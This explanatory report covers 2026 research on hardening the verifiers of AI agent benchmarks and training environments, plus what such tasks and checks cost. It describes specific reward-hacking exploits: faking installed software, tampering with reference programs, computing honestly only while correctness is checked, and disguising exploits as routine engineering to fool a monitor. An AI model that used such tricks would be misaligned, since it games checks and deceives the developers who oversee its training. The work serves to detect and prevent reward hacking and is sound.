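Most of the patches in developers' accounts came from engineers who read rollouts, found an exploit and rewrote a check. In 2026 several research teams gave this work to language models and measured quantities missing from the developers' accounts, such as how many tasks have exploits, how many patches a set of tasks needs, and how many honest solutions the patches reject.

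### How many tasks have exploits

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) begins with an audit of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent works through a command-line terminal, for instance to repair a script or configure a server. The researchers told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to pass each task's verifier without doing the task. The models could not read the verifier's code. They passed 4,848 times, and a judging model classified three quarters of those passes as exploits. The exploits affected 323 tasks, or 16%. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

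*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, counted 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. Both papers report 3,632 successful exploits, so they probably describe the same audit. For Terminal Bench 2.0, one of the five benchmarks, the count rose from 13 of 89 tasks in the earlier paper to 47 in the follow-up. The benchmarks overlap, so the totals depend on how the researchers removed duplicates, which may explain the difference.

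Neither percentage predicts how often a model would cheat in training, because these models were told to cheat. The audit could also have missed exploits that none of the three models found. People have been repairing the same tasks by hand. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) mention in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that a later release of the benchmark revised 28 of its 89 tasks after a community review.

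Many tasks had several independent exploits. One task required agents to set up a virtual display. Agents passed by faking the installed software, faking the running process, or replacing the tool that reports the display's settings. Patching any one of these exploits would have left the other two open.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues built a loop of three language-model agents to find and close such exploits. A hacker agent gets up to three attempts to earn the full reward without doing the task. If one succeeds, a fixer agent reads the record of the attack and edits the verifier or the container to block it. A solver agent then attempts the patched task honestly. If the solver passes, the loop keeps the patch, and the hacker attacks the new version. If the solver fails, the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong. The loop runs for up to ten rounds of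 attack and stops early if all three of the hacker's attempts fail. It excludes any task that the solver can't pass at the start.

In the Roman-numeral task, the loop would reject the over-tight ban on stored tables as soon as the solver's honest converter failed.

The researchers added two features to help the loop find more exploits. The hacker can read the verifier's code, which lets a weaker model find flaws that a stronger one might find without seeing the code. Fixers working on different tasks also share a store of patches, so when one repairs test code that many tasks use, the others can import the repair.

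Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer. The researchers then tested the patched verifiers with stronger models that could not read the code, mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro. They mainly measured the **attack success rate**, the share of deliberate exploit attempts that earn the verifier's reward.

### A verifier that rejected every honest solution

KernelBench, the set of GPU programming tasks in which several developers had already found exploits, was the easier test because its 100 first-level tasks share one verifier. The team ran the loop on these tasks for about a day, then tested the resulting verifier on one matrix-multiplication task. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 133 attacks with hints from 15 published exploits, 49 attacks without hints, and 49 honest attempts.

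| Verifier | Attacks with hints that worked | Attacks without hints that worked | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Final version from the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final version after relaxing two checks | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The loop had blocked every honest program along with every attack. To save time, the team had used the benchmark's reference solution as the solver. Honest programs usually need the standard PyTorch function for loading custom GPU code, which the task instructions recommend, but the reference solution never calls it. When the fixers blocked that function as well as the exploits, the reference solution still passed, so the loop kept the patches.

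One fixer found the problem at iteration 11, when a test program it had written failed. After the fixer narrowed the patch, the verifier accepted 94% of Gemini's honest programs but only 22% of Claude Opus 4.7's, which more often used a technique that another strict patch had broken. In the next two iterations, the fixer again imported the broad version from the shared store, which had also spread useful patches, and acceptance fell back to zero.

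The researchers fixed this with one more call to the fixer. They showed it the verifier and an honest program that failed, and it removed the two restrictions without letting any of the attacks succeed again. But when the same change was made to the iteration 5 verifier, which had stopped every attack without hints, 61% of those attacks succeeded, probably because the over-tight checks were all that had blocked them. By iteration 8 the verifier had other defences, and the team could relax it safely.

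The shared store worked well on these tasks, which fits the prediction that tasks with common code need fewer patches each. When the hacker could not read the verifier, sharing cut the success rate of attacks with hints from 52% to 6%. Fixers contributed 171 shared changes in total, and the final verifier for the tested task contained code from 15 of them, all made by fixers working on other tasks. The other 156 left no code in that verifier, which is a lot of duplicated or replaced work for a single piece of shared software.

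The zero also applies only to attackers who can't read the verifier. The loop's own hacker, which could read it for most of the run, was still finding new exploits when the run ended. One of its methods was to slow down the reference program that the verifier used for comparison, which none of 49 attackers without access to the code thought of doing.

### Tasks that share less

Terminal Bench was harder, and its tasks have separate tests and share only the code that launches them. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on 77 of these tasks, this time with Gemini 3 Flash as the solver. The success rate of attacks without hints fell from 39% before hardening to 17% afterwards. For attacks based on eight published exploits, all of which tamper with software the verifier relies on, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

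The share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%, so the patched verifiers rejected roughly one in seven honest solutions that would have passed before, even though a solver had approved each patch. In one task, the agent had to debug a program that fits a statistical model. The fixer added a test that compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. The test blocked programs that faked a successful fit, but it also rejected correct programs that used a slightly different objective. These rejections count toward $L$ in the cost formula.

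The team also ran the loop without each of its two additions. The figures for the original tasks differ slightly from those above because they combine several runs.

| Version of the loop | Attacks with hints that worked | Attacks without hints that worked | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 52% | 42% | 79% |
| Hacker reads verifier, fixers share patches | 40% | 17% | 65% |
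| Hacker reads verifier, no sharing | 46% | 24% | 73% |
| Hacker can't read verifier, fixers share patches | 56% | 22% | 77% |

The version that blocked the most attacks also rejected honest work most often. When the hacker couldn't read the verifier, attacks with hints succeeded slightly more often after hardening. The increase was larger, from 43% to 51%, when a judging model removed attempts that had really solved the task. The researchers think the fixers added new scripts that the known exploits could hijack, without identifying the weakness those exploits used. This supports the earlier suggestion that patches can create exploits.

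Some tasks can't have a reliable verifier. In one, the agent must erase a file by overwriting it several times, but inside the container the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. Changing the tests wouldn't make the two distinguishable, so the maintainers would have to rebuild the environment or drop the task.

### Isolation first, then patches

Zeng and colleagues added a step before the loop. Their software runs the reference solution and uses the list of files it changes to decide which files an agent may submit. The verifier then runs in a fresh container that receives only those files, so the agent can't tamper with the tests or the tools that run them. Reflection had used a similar separation when it trained its Beam model.

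They also made patch approval stricter. A reviewing model checks that the patch hasn't weakened the tests or changed the task. Stored honest solutions must still pass, and a new solver must then complete the task without seeing any of those solutions.

GPT-5.6 Luna hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and three stronger models then attacked them. The defences improved, as measured by the results for Claude Opus 5.

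| State of the tasks | Attacks without hints that worked | Attacks that worked when the attacker could read the verifier | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| After isolation | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

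Isolation accounted for more than two thirds of the fall in attacks without hints. It had an even larger effect on the published exploits, cutting their success rate from 95% to 18%. Without it, those exploits still worked 82% of the time after 15 rounds of patching. Separating the system from its evaluation also had the largest effect in the earlier *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Isolation did little against attackers who could read the verifier, since they could submit permitted files that exploited weak tests.

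The rounds of patching then gave diminishing returns, as the discovery model predicted. The success rate of attacks without hints fell by about 6 percentage points per round over the first two rounds, and by about 0.1 points per round over the last ten. For attackers who could read the verifier, the decline slowed from nearly 10 points per round to about 1 but did not stop, and they could still exploit 72% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. Some of the slowdown reflects less searching in later rounds, because the loop stops working on a task when the hacker finds nothing.

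A loop can stop before it has removed every exploit. In one KernelBench task, the hacker first tampered with saved reference answers. After the fixer blocked this, the hacker read the answers, then altered the reference program, then did the real calculation only when the verifier was checking correctness, and finally reused a stored result. After five patches, three attacks in a row failed and the loop classified the task as robust. Claude Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the work to a processor the timer wasn't measuring. In the discovery model, a run of failed attacks is already weak evidence that no exploits remain, and it is weaker still when the next attacker is more capable.

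Across the 53 KernelBench tasks in this study, isolation and patching reduced the success rate of attacks without hints to 0–2%, depending on the attacker, which agrees with the earlier result. But when attackers could read the verifier, 44–81% of attempts still worked.

The approval checks greatly reduced over-tight patching. After 15 rounds on Terminal Bench, the tasks accepted 91% of Claude Opus 5's honest attempts with the checks but only 71% without them, and most of that loss came in the first two rounds. Testing a patch against stored solutions isn't enough. One patch worked with all 11 stored solutions but left out a file that a new solver's program needed. The loop rejected the patch, and the fixer added the file. Even with every check, acceptance fell from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on SETA, a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks.

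Zeng and colleagues estimated that the language models cost about \$1.45 per Terminal Bench task, or \$153 altogether, not counting some of the judging and review. They also tried a cheaper method, costing about \$25, which collected up to 15 attacks on the isolated tasks and then made a single repair. With the approval checks in place, it reduced the success rate of attackers who could read the verifier by 13 points, compared with 33 for the full loop. The single repair therefore cost about \$2 per point and the loop about \$4.60, another sign of diminishing returns.

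### Repairing tasks while a model trains on them

Unlike the researchers in the experiments above, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Tencent trained a model on the repaired tasks, in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They made 256 small programming projects with known flaws, in eight families of 32. Projects in a family shared a kind of flaw, such as tests that the model could edit or expected answers that it could read.

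In this method, the model always receives the current verifier's reward, even for an exploit. Software checks what the program did in each passing rollout for signs of an exploit, such as changes to the tests, reads of data files or settings during testing, and interference with how the tests compare answers or finish. It also reruns the program in a clean container. If something looks wrong, a second model, Qwen3-32B, writes a patch while training continues.

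The patch takes effect only if it gets through three automatic gates:

1. The instruction and the existing scored tests must be intact.
2. The exploit that triggered the repair must now fail.
3. The reference solution and earlier honest solutions must still pass.

The software can also copy a successful patch to similar projects, where it again has to leave the tests intact and let legitimate solutions pass.

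The gates also protect against false alarms. When the detector flags an honest solution by mistake, a patch would have to make that solution fail while letting the reference pass, which is impossible if the tests give all correct solutions the same result. In two of the runs, 448 false alarms led to repair attempts, and the gates rejected every attempt. But tests don't always give correct solutions the same result. The over-tight KernelBench patches failed honest programs and passed the reference, so gates like these could have accepted them. The stored honest solutions reduce this risk if they are varied enough.

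### Penalties, filtering and repair compared

Lu and colleagues compared repair with other ways a developer can respond to an exploit. They started every run from the same 4-billion-parameter model and trained it for 160 steps, or 40,960 rollouts. They then tested each trained model on 120 new tasks with unpatched flaws, allowing eight attempts per task. The starting model solved 24.2% of these tasks at least once.

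| What the team did | Exploits, share of training rollouts | Exploits, share of attempts at new tasks | New tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Gave flagged rollouts no reward | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Discarded flagged tasks | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Left flagged rollouts out of the update (masking) | 0.23% | 0.10% | 40.0% |
| Repaired each task separately before training | 37.2% | 84.7% | 20.8% |
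| Repaired before training and copied the patches | 0.05% | 0.31% | 41.7% |
| Repaired each task separately during training | 0.30% | 0.21% | 44.2% |
| Repaired during training and copied the patches | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

In the runs where exploits spread, the model solved slightly fewer new tasks after training than before, but it solved many more in the runs where something stopped the exploits.

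Discarding tasks was no better than doing nothing. The detector sometimes flagged honest solutions, and one false alarm was enough to remove a task. If the detector had a 5% chance of flagging each honest solution, a task with 16 honest solutions would have a 56% chance of removal each time it came up. By step 55, only 5 of the 256 tasks remained.

A penalty and a completed repair both leave a real exploit with no reward, but their effects differ when the detector makes a mistake. Slow but correct programs ran out of time in the clean container, so the penalty took the reward from more than ten times as many honest solutions as exploits. When a monitoring model instead penalised suspicious reasoning, the trained model learned to present its exploits as routine engineering, and they made up 39.6% of rollouts.

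Masking doesn't penalize mistakes, but it discards information. In 18.2% of the groups of attempts that the algorithm compares, every remaining attempt had the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. The researchers attribute this to exploits displacing honest solutions on hard tasks. But exploits made up only 0.23% of rollouts in that run, so false alarms and ordinary failures probably account for many of these groups. Cheating does seem more common on hard tasks. In the run with no defence, exploits took hold 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and Roth and colleagues also found that agents opened planted answer files more often when tasks were harder.

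Repair during training with copied patches gave the best result, but its lead over the other successful methods is uncertain. The model solved 56 of the 120 new tasks, compared with 50 after repair before training, also with copied patches, 48 with masking and 46 with penalties. The team made each run only once, with the same random seed, and its statistical tests account for the choice of tasks but not for chance differences between training runs. In another run, which delayed each patch by 50 steps, the model solved 47 tasks. Penalising flagged rollouts, without fixing any verifiers, raised the number solved from 26 to 46, two thirds of the improvement from the full repair method.

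### When to repair

Repairing each task separately before training fixed only 9 of the 256 tasks, because the untrained model rarely found the exploits that needed fixing. Copying patches to other tasks raised coverage to 192 tasks, with six direct patches and 186 copies covering every task in six of the eight families. The other 64 tasks stayed unpatched, but exploits still made up only 0.05% of training rollouts. The researchers suggest that 64 unpatched tasks were too few for the model to learn to cheat. Developers may therefore get most of the benefit by repairing most environments before training, even if some exploits appear only later.

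When repairs started too late, they did not stop the model from cheating on unpatched tasks. In one run, the team began repairs with a model that had already learned to cheat. Exploits on the training tasks fell from 88% of rollouts to none within two steps, but on the new, unpatched tasks they still made up 86% of rollouts after 80 steps. A developer in that position might have to go back to an earlier copy of the model and retrain it, which is the retraining cost $T_r$ in the cost formula.

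The repairs themselves used little compute. With copying, the software secured all 256 tasks with 11 direct patches and 341 copies, using 0.49 GPU-hours. Without copying, it made 82 direct patches to 81 tasks in 0.86 GPU-hours. Each full training run took between 108 and 196 GPU-hours, so even repair without copying added less than 1%. These figures exclude the time people spent designing the detectors and the seven kinds of patch that the repairing model could choose from. Lu and colleagues don't report that time.

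### Where copied fixes stop helping

The experiment's design favoured copying patches between tasks, because each kind of flaw had a family of 32 tasks built around it and one good patch could fix them all. Real collections of tasks are more varied. The software didn't need labels for the families, since it did about as well when it matched tasks by their file permissions and test structure, but tasks made from the same template are easy to match.

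The researchers had also planted the flaws that their detectors were meant to catch. To check whether the detectors worked beyond those flaws, they tested two kinds of leak that were absent from the model's training, and the detectors caught all 731 exploits. Both kinds were hidden copies of the answers, though, so they were fairly similar to those the researchers had planned for.

The model was small, and the team had trained it on 3,000 examples of exploits and 8,000 honest solutions before the experiment. It could therefore use some exploits from the start, and a model without that training might have found them later or not at all. Every task was a single edit to a Python project. An agent that works for hours with databases or outside services would have many more ways to cheat, and its rollouts would be harder to check.

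A separate experiment is a better test of how far fixes can be shared. The team made 32 tasks with well-protected verifiers whose only weakness was having just two or three tests each. Isolation couldn't help because the verifiers were already isolated. Instead, the software created five new inputs for each task and compared the answers from programs that had passed. In the Roman-numeral task, a real converter and the three-line program would give different answers for XIV, so at least one must be wrong. The repairing model then added tests to tell such programs apart.

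This reduced exploits from 22.3% of rollouts to 2.1%, but it took 88 patches for 32 tasks, or 2.75 per task. The eight families had needed 11 direct patches for 256 tasks, or about 0.04 per task. The 64-fold difference fits the prediction that sharing saves the most on tampering and the least on gaps in the tests.

The extra tests had no clear benefit for the trained model, which solved 35.0% of new tasks. A model trained in a run where the repairs had barely reduced exploits solved the same share, and one trained with isolation alone solved 31.7%. These runs lasted only 60 steps, so the harm from leaving such exploits open might have appeared later. The harm might also be small enough that a developer could reasonably leave some of them open.

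### Old benchmarks and new models

The theoretical argument also predicted that patching would take more work again when a stronger system was run in an old environment. Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, came close to testing this directly in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026). They examined 3,810 passing rollouts from several generations of models on five benchmarks, using models as judges to look for direct evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited the task.

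On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed exploit rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A benchmark that had looked fairly sound therefore needed repair again within a few model releases. The share then fell with the next models, to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

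These comparisons are imperfect because the agents did not all have the same access to the internet or to the projects' history. A model that stops cheating may also fail the task, which removes that task from the count. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Claude Fable 5, which had used an exploit on 12 of them. On the 36 tasks that both passed, the share with an exploit still fell from 67% to 11%. Greater ability therefore doesn't always bring more exploits, and a developer can't forecast the patching work for a new model from its general ability alone. The flaws also remain in the tasks when a model passes without exploiting them, so a later model could still use them.

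Most of the exploits used a few recurring weaknesses, above all project histories that contained the solution, as in the SWE-bench leak of 2025. This favours shared fixes. However, Luo and colleagues found in three detailed repairs that blocking the recorded exploit was not enough, because the agent could sometimes reach the same hidden information by another route. They therefore tested patches by replaying the old exploit and then running new attempts from scratch. With the final patches, no attempt reached the protected information, and the judges accepted every pass as legitimate. If a patch left no honest passes, the team treated the task as sealed but not ready for use.

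The second gate in the Tencent experiment replays only the exploits that triggered a repair, so it could approve a patch that leaves another exploit possible. Continued training would then test the patch against new attempts, but the model would receive full reward for the first attempts that found the remaining exploit.

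## Prices, labour and computing

In the repair experiments, hardening a task cost about \$1.45 in language-model fees. AI companies pay at least a hundred times as much for the task itself. Most of the public prices come from the interviews by Barber and Denain.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Most tasks | \$200 to \$2,000 |
| An especially complex software task (rare) | About \$20,000 |
| A simple copy of a website | About \$20,000 |
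| A copy of a complex product such as Slack | About \$300,000 |
| A contract with one seller | Six to seven figures per quarter |

The website price originated with SemiAnalysis. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that sellers hire overseas developers to build copies of sites such as DoorDash, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks, a \$20,000 website adds \$100 to the cost of each, and a \$300,000 product adds \$1,500.

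Developers can also extract tasks automatically from the history of public software projects. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, which would have cost between \$5 million and \$49 million at the interviewees' prices. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project called SWE-rebench, which starts with 450,000 proposed code changes and filters out the unsuitable ones. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the programmers' fix and every failing test passes afterwards, and 21,336 tasks meet all its conditions. These checks don't rule out exploits or tests that are too strict, so developers may have to spend some of the savings on auditing.

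Prices also depend on how many customers share a product. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, selling a finished environment to another customer costs almost nothing. Chinese developers have reportedly bought the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know these are good. New environments often have bugs or reward the wrong behaviour, so a later customer may benefit from repairs that an earlier one paid for.

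### Environment budgets and computing budgets

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over \$1 billion on environments in the following year, the largest reported figure for one company. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year on coding and computer-use environments and projected that this would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If spending started at \$50 million, it would reach \$150–250 million, far below the sum discussed.

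Figures from later in 2026 confirm that the market is large, but most don't isolate environments. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language article based on reporting by The Information, put the revenue of Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data, at \$614 million for the first half of the year. Mercor sells many kinds of data and evaluation, and announced only in July that it was buying Deeptune, which builds environments. Forbes estimated that six Chinese developers spend about \$500 million a year with American data companies, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that this also covers more than environments.

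Halluminate, a company with nine employees, builds simulated environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said that it was profitable and that its annualised revenue had passed the mid-eight figures, or very roughly \$50 million (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*).

Even a \$1 billion environment budget is small beside the cost of computing. Barber and Denain compare it with the roughly \$19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. It would be about 5% of that, although the two figures are for different companies. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly \$10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, \$1 billion would be about 2.5% of a year's spending, though this total isn't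 limited to research.

Wasting one per cent of \$19 billion in computing would cost \$190 million, enough to buy 190,000 tasks at \$1,000 each.

### The Mechanize estimate

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much computing a developer spends on a single task. They wrote it for Mechanize, which sells environments and would benefit if its customers accepted higher prices. In their experience, one attempt at a task for a leading model already took about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. Such lengths seemed to be growing fivefold a year, so they assumed 500,000 tokens within a year. They multiplied this by the price of output from xAI's Grok 4, at \$15 per million tokens, and by 64 attempts:

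$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

A developer that used the task in five runs, counting both research and production, would spend \$2,400 on computing for it. At the August 2025 figure of 100,000 tokens, the cost would be \$96 per run, or \$480 for five. This is probably the basis for their advice that spending much less than \$500 on a task was already inefficient.

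The 500,000 tokens were a forecast. Wu told Shao that Halluminate's environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful, or grow about 2.8 to 4 times more complex each year. Longer attempts are one form of that complexity, so his estimate gives some support to rapid growth, though not quite to a fivefold rate. But models also come to need fewer tokens for any given task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* cites a mathematics benchmark on which reaching about 27% accuracy took some 43 million tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million with a newer model that December. Old tasks therefore become cheaper to train on, but a developer that keeps buying harder ones may save nothing.

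The \$15 price is what a customer paid, including any profit. Erdil and colleagues use it because a processor busy with training can't serve customers, so the developer gives up that income. This is reasonable if customers would have used all the processors. Otherwise, the developer's running cost is the better figure, and it is probably lower. The record of an attempt also includes files and command output that the agent only read, and developers usually charge less for reading than for writing.

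PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) shows list prices of up to \$50 per million output tokens in July 2026, which would raise the estimate. The estimate also leaves out the computing needed to update the model after each batch of attempts. ChinaTalk cites a study in which the attempts took more than 70% of training time, so the other steps would add at most about 43%.

Erdil and colleagues take the number of attempts from DeepSeek-R1. The five uses are their own assumption, which they call conservative. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees also thought in terms of 64 or 128 attempts. Kourabi and Patel report that developers keep purchased website copies for later models, but individual tasks may stop being useful sooner. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

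Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Assumption changed | Computing for one run | Computing for all uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | \$480 | \$2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt | \$96 | \$480 |
| \$5 per million tokens | \$160 | \$800 |
| \$50 per million tokens | \$1,600 | \$8,000 |
| 128 attempts | \$960 | \$4,800 |
| Two uses | \$480 | \$960 |

The estimate could easily be three to five times too high or too low, and further off if several assumptions are wrong.

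Erdil and colleagues also predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, because computing and good tasks are each worth little without the other. Most of the prices that Barber and Denain collected a few months later were still below \$2,000. Erdil and colleagues compared cheap tasks to cheap tyres on a Ferrari, but even the right tyres cost a small fraction of the price of the car. It makes sense to pay more for a task when a cheaper one would waste computing, but that doesn't mean developers should spend similar amounts on tasks and computing.

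### When a check pays for itself

The same reasoning is more convincing when it concerns checking. Let $p$ be the probability that training will find an exploit in a task, $K$ the computing that the exploit would waste, and $c$ the cost of checking the task beforehand. If the check always finds the exploit and the repair is free, checking pays when $pK > c$, so the break-even probability is

$$p^* = \frac{c}{K}$$

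Suppose an engineer can check a task in an hour, at a cost of \$60. If the developer will use the task in one run costing \$480, the check pays for itself when the probability of an exploit is above 12.5%. If the developer will use it in five runs costing a total of \$2,400, the break-even probability is 2.5%.

Real checks miss some exploits and occasionally spoil a good task. If a check catches a share $d$ of the exploits, and there is a probability $q$ that the resulting patch makes the task useless, the break-even probability rises to

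$$p^* = \frac{c/K + q}{d}$$

| Quality of the \$60 check | Break-even, \$480 at stake | Break-even, \$2,400 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every exploit | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Catches half | 25% | 5% |
| Catches half and spoils one task in 100 | 27% | 7% |

Zhong and colleagues found exploits in 16% of the tasks they audited, but a model in ordinary training would probably find fewer. An hour of human checking per task is therefore hard to justify for a single run at these prices, but it may well be worthwhile for tasks that a developer will reuse. Automatic repair at \$1.45 would break even for a single run at an exploit rate of about 0.3% if it worked perfectly, so a developer could reasonably try it on almost every task.

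The value of $K$ can differ greatly from the computing spent on one task. If the model finds the exploit late, less is wasted because it still learned from its earlier attempts. But the model may also learn to cheat on other tasks, as in the Tencent experiment, and the exploit could then spoil much of the run. A flaw in a verifier shared by 1,000 tasks could waste \$480,000 in a single run. A week of an engineer's time to check that verifier would cost \$5,000, and would pay for itself if the probability of such a flaw were just over 1%.

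The inequality also limits how much a buyer should spend on checking. With an exploit probability of 16% and \$2,400 at stake, even a perfect check is worth no more than \$384, well under half the price of a \$1,000 task. Spending more than half of that price on exploit checks would make sense only if the probability were above about 21% or the damage spread beyond the task. The economic case for checking is strong, but it doesn't imply that exploit checks should make up most of the cost of making a task.

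### People and reviews in benchmark audits

You can't tell from a task's price how many people checked it. OpenAI has published these numbers for three reviews of coding benchmarks, but not the hours worked. Benchmarks are for testing models, but developers make many training tasks the same way, using past repairs to public software.

| Benchmark and year | Tasks reviewed by people | Reviewers per task | Individual reviews |
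|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | 1,699 | 3 | 5,097 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | 138 | At least 6 | At least 828 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 2026 | 286 | 5 | 1,430 |

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first review. The company employed 93 Python developers, who each had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI rejected it if any of them found a serious fault, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI kept 500 for the new benchmark, after about ten reviews for each task kept. If each review took half an hour at \$100 an hour, checking would have cost about \$510 per task kept, which is within the price range for a new task.

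Very little of that work concerned exploits. Reviewers rated whether the description contained enough information and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. One task, for example, required the exact wording of a warning that the original programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. Reviewers could mention in an open comment field that a test seemed easy to game, but they didn't rate this separately.

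The second review, reported in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), looked for the same kinds of fault. Engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and another team checked every fault they reported. The engineers found serious problems in 82 tasks, or 59.4%. In 49 of these, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't specify, such as the name of a new function. In 26, the tests required features that the description didn't mention, and the other seven had various faults.

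All 138 tasks had passed the 2024 review, so three reviewers per task had missed faults in at least 16% of the benchmark. Careful checking takes a lot of labour. But the second review doesn't measure how often wrong solutions pass, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed. If a task's tests had accepted any answer, o3 would have passed every time and the task would not have been in the sample.

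OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from its training on public text. Changing the verifier can't remove the answers from a model's training data, so the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

It later withdrew that recommendation too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five engineers reviewed each one and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, AI agents investigated the same tasks and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 to be broken.

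This time OpenAI had a category for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose it more often than any other label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. These tasks made up about 28% and 15% of those each review judged broken. The other main categories (overly strict tests, descriptions that omit requirements, and misleading descriptions) mostly cause correct or reasonable solutions to fail. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an account of a separate audit of the whole set, estimated that 15–24% of the benchmark's tasks were unsolvable, but that estimate doesn't cover tasks that are too easy to pass.

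By the best available count, a minority of the faults in this kind of task let wrong solutions pass. Some of the wrong solutions that pass are not exploits, since a model can submit an incomplete repair without realising it. However, OpenAI's four main categories of fault don't include leaked answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

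### The part of the price that pays for blocking exploits

A task's price has to cover building it, subject experts, quality control, overheads and profit. As a rough guide to the proportions, 茄子 reports that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, and that its gross margin rose from about 27% last year to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If a \$1,000 task had the same proportions, about \$670 would go to the people who made and checked it.

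If 30% of this, or about \$200, pays for quality control, and the time is divided in proportion to the faults in SWE-bench Pro, then 15–28% of it goes on tests that let wrong solutions pass. That comes to \$30–56, or 3–6% of the price. But exploits may be much harder to find and fix than other faults. If each one takes five times as long, the cost rises to about \$94–132, or 9–13% of the price. Even if all the quality control were spent on exploits, it would make up only 20% of the price.

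This calculation combines an invented share for quality control with figures from two different sources. Mercor sells mostly other kinds of data, and nobody wrote the SWE-bench Pro tasks specifically for AI models. A seller whose engineers spend most of their time attacking their own verifiers would have a much higher share. The example shows only that a price can be high even when it covers little work on exploits.

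The full price is an upper limit on what the seller spent on exploits if that one sale covers the seller's costs. Often it doesn't have to, because the seller can sell the same task to several customers. For example, a company could spend \$3,000 on a task and sell it to four customers at \$1,000 each. Kourabi and Patel also note that investors may subsidise sellers. A safer limit is the total the seller receives for the task, including any subsidy.

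Revenue is also a poor measure of hours worked. If Halluminate earns \$50 million a year, it earns about \$5.5 million per employee, but it also relies on a network of outside experts. Wu expects the environments to need constant extension as models improve, so some of the revenue pays for added complexity that would be needed even if no model ever found an exploit.

Beyond the purchase price, buyers may have to pay to audit rollouts, patch a verifier after training has started, or repeat a run. If a developer buys a \$1,000 task and repeats one \$480 run because of an exploit, its total spending on the task rises from \$1,480 to \$1,960, excluding the cost of finding the fault.
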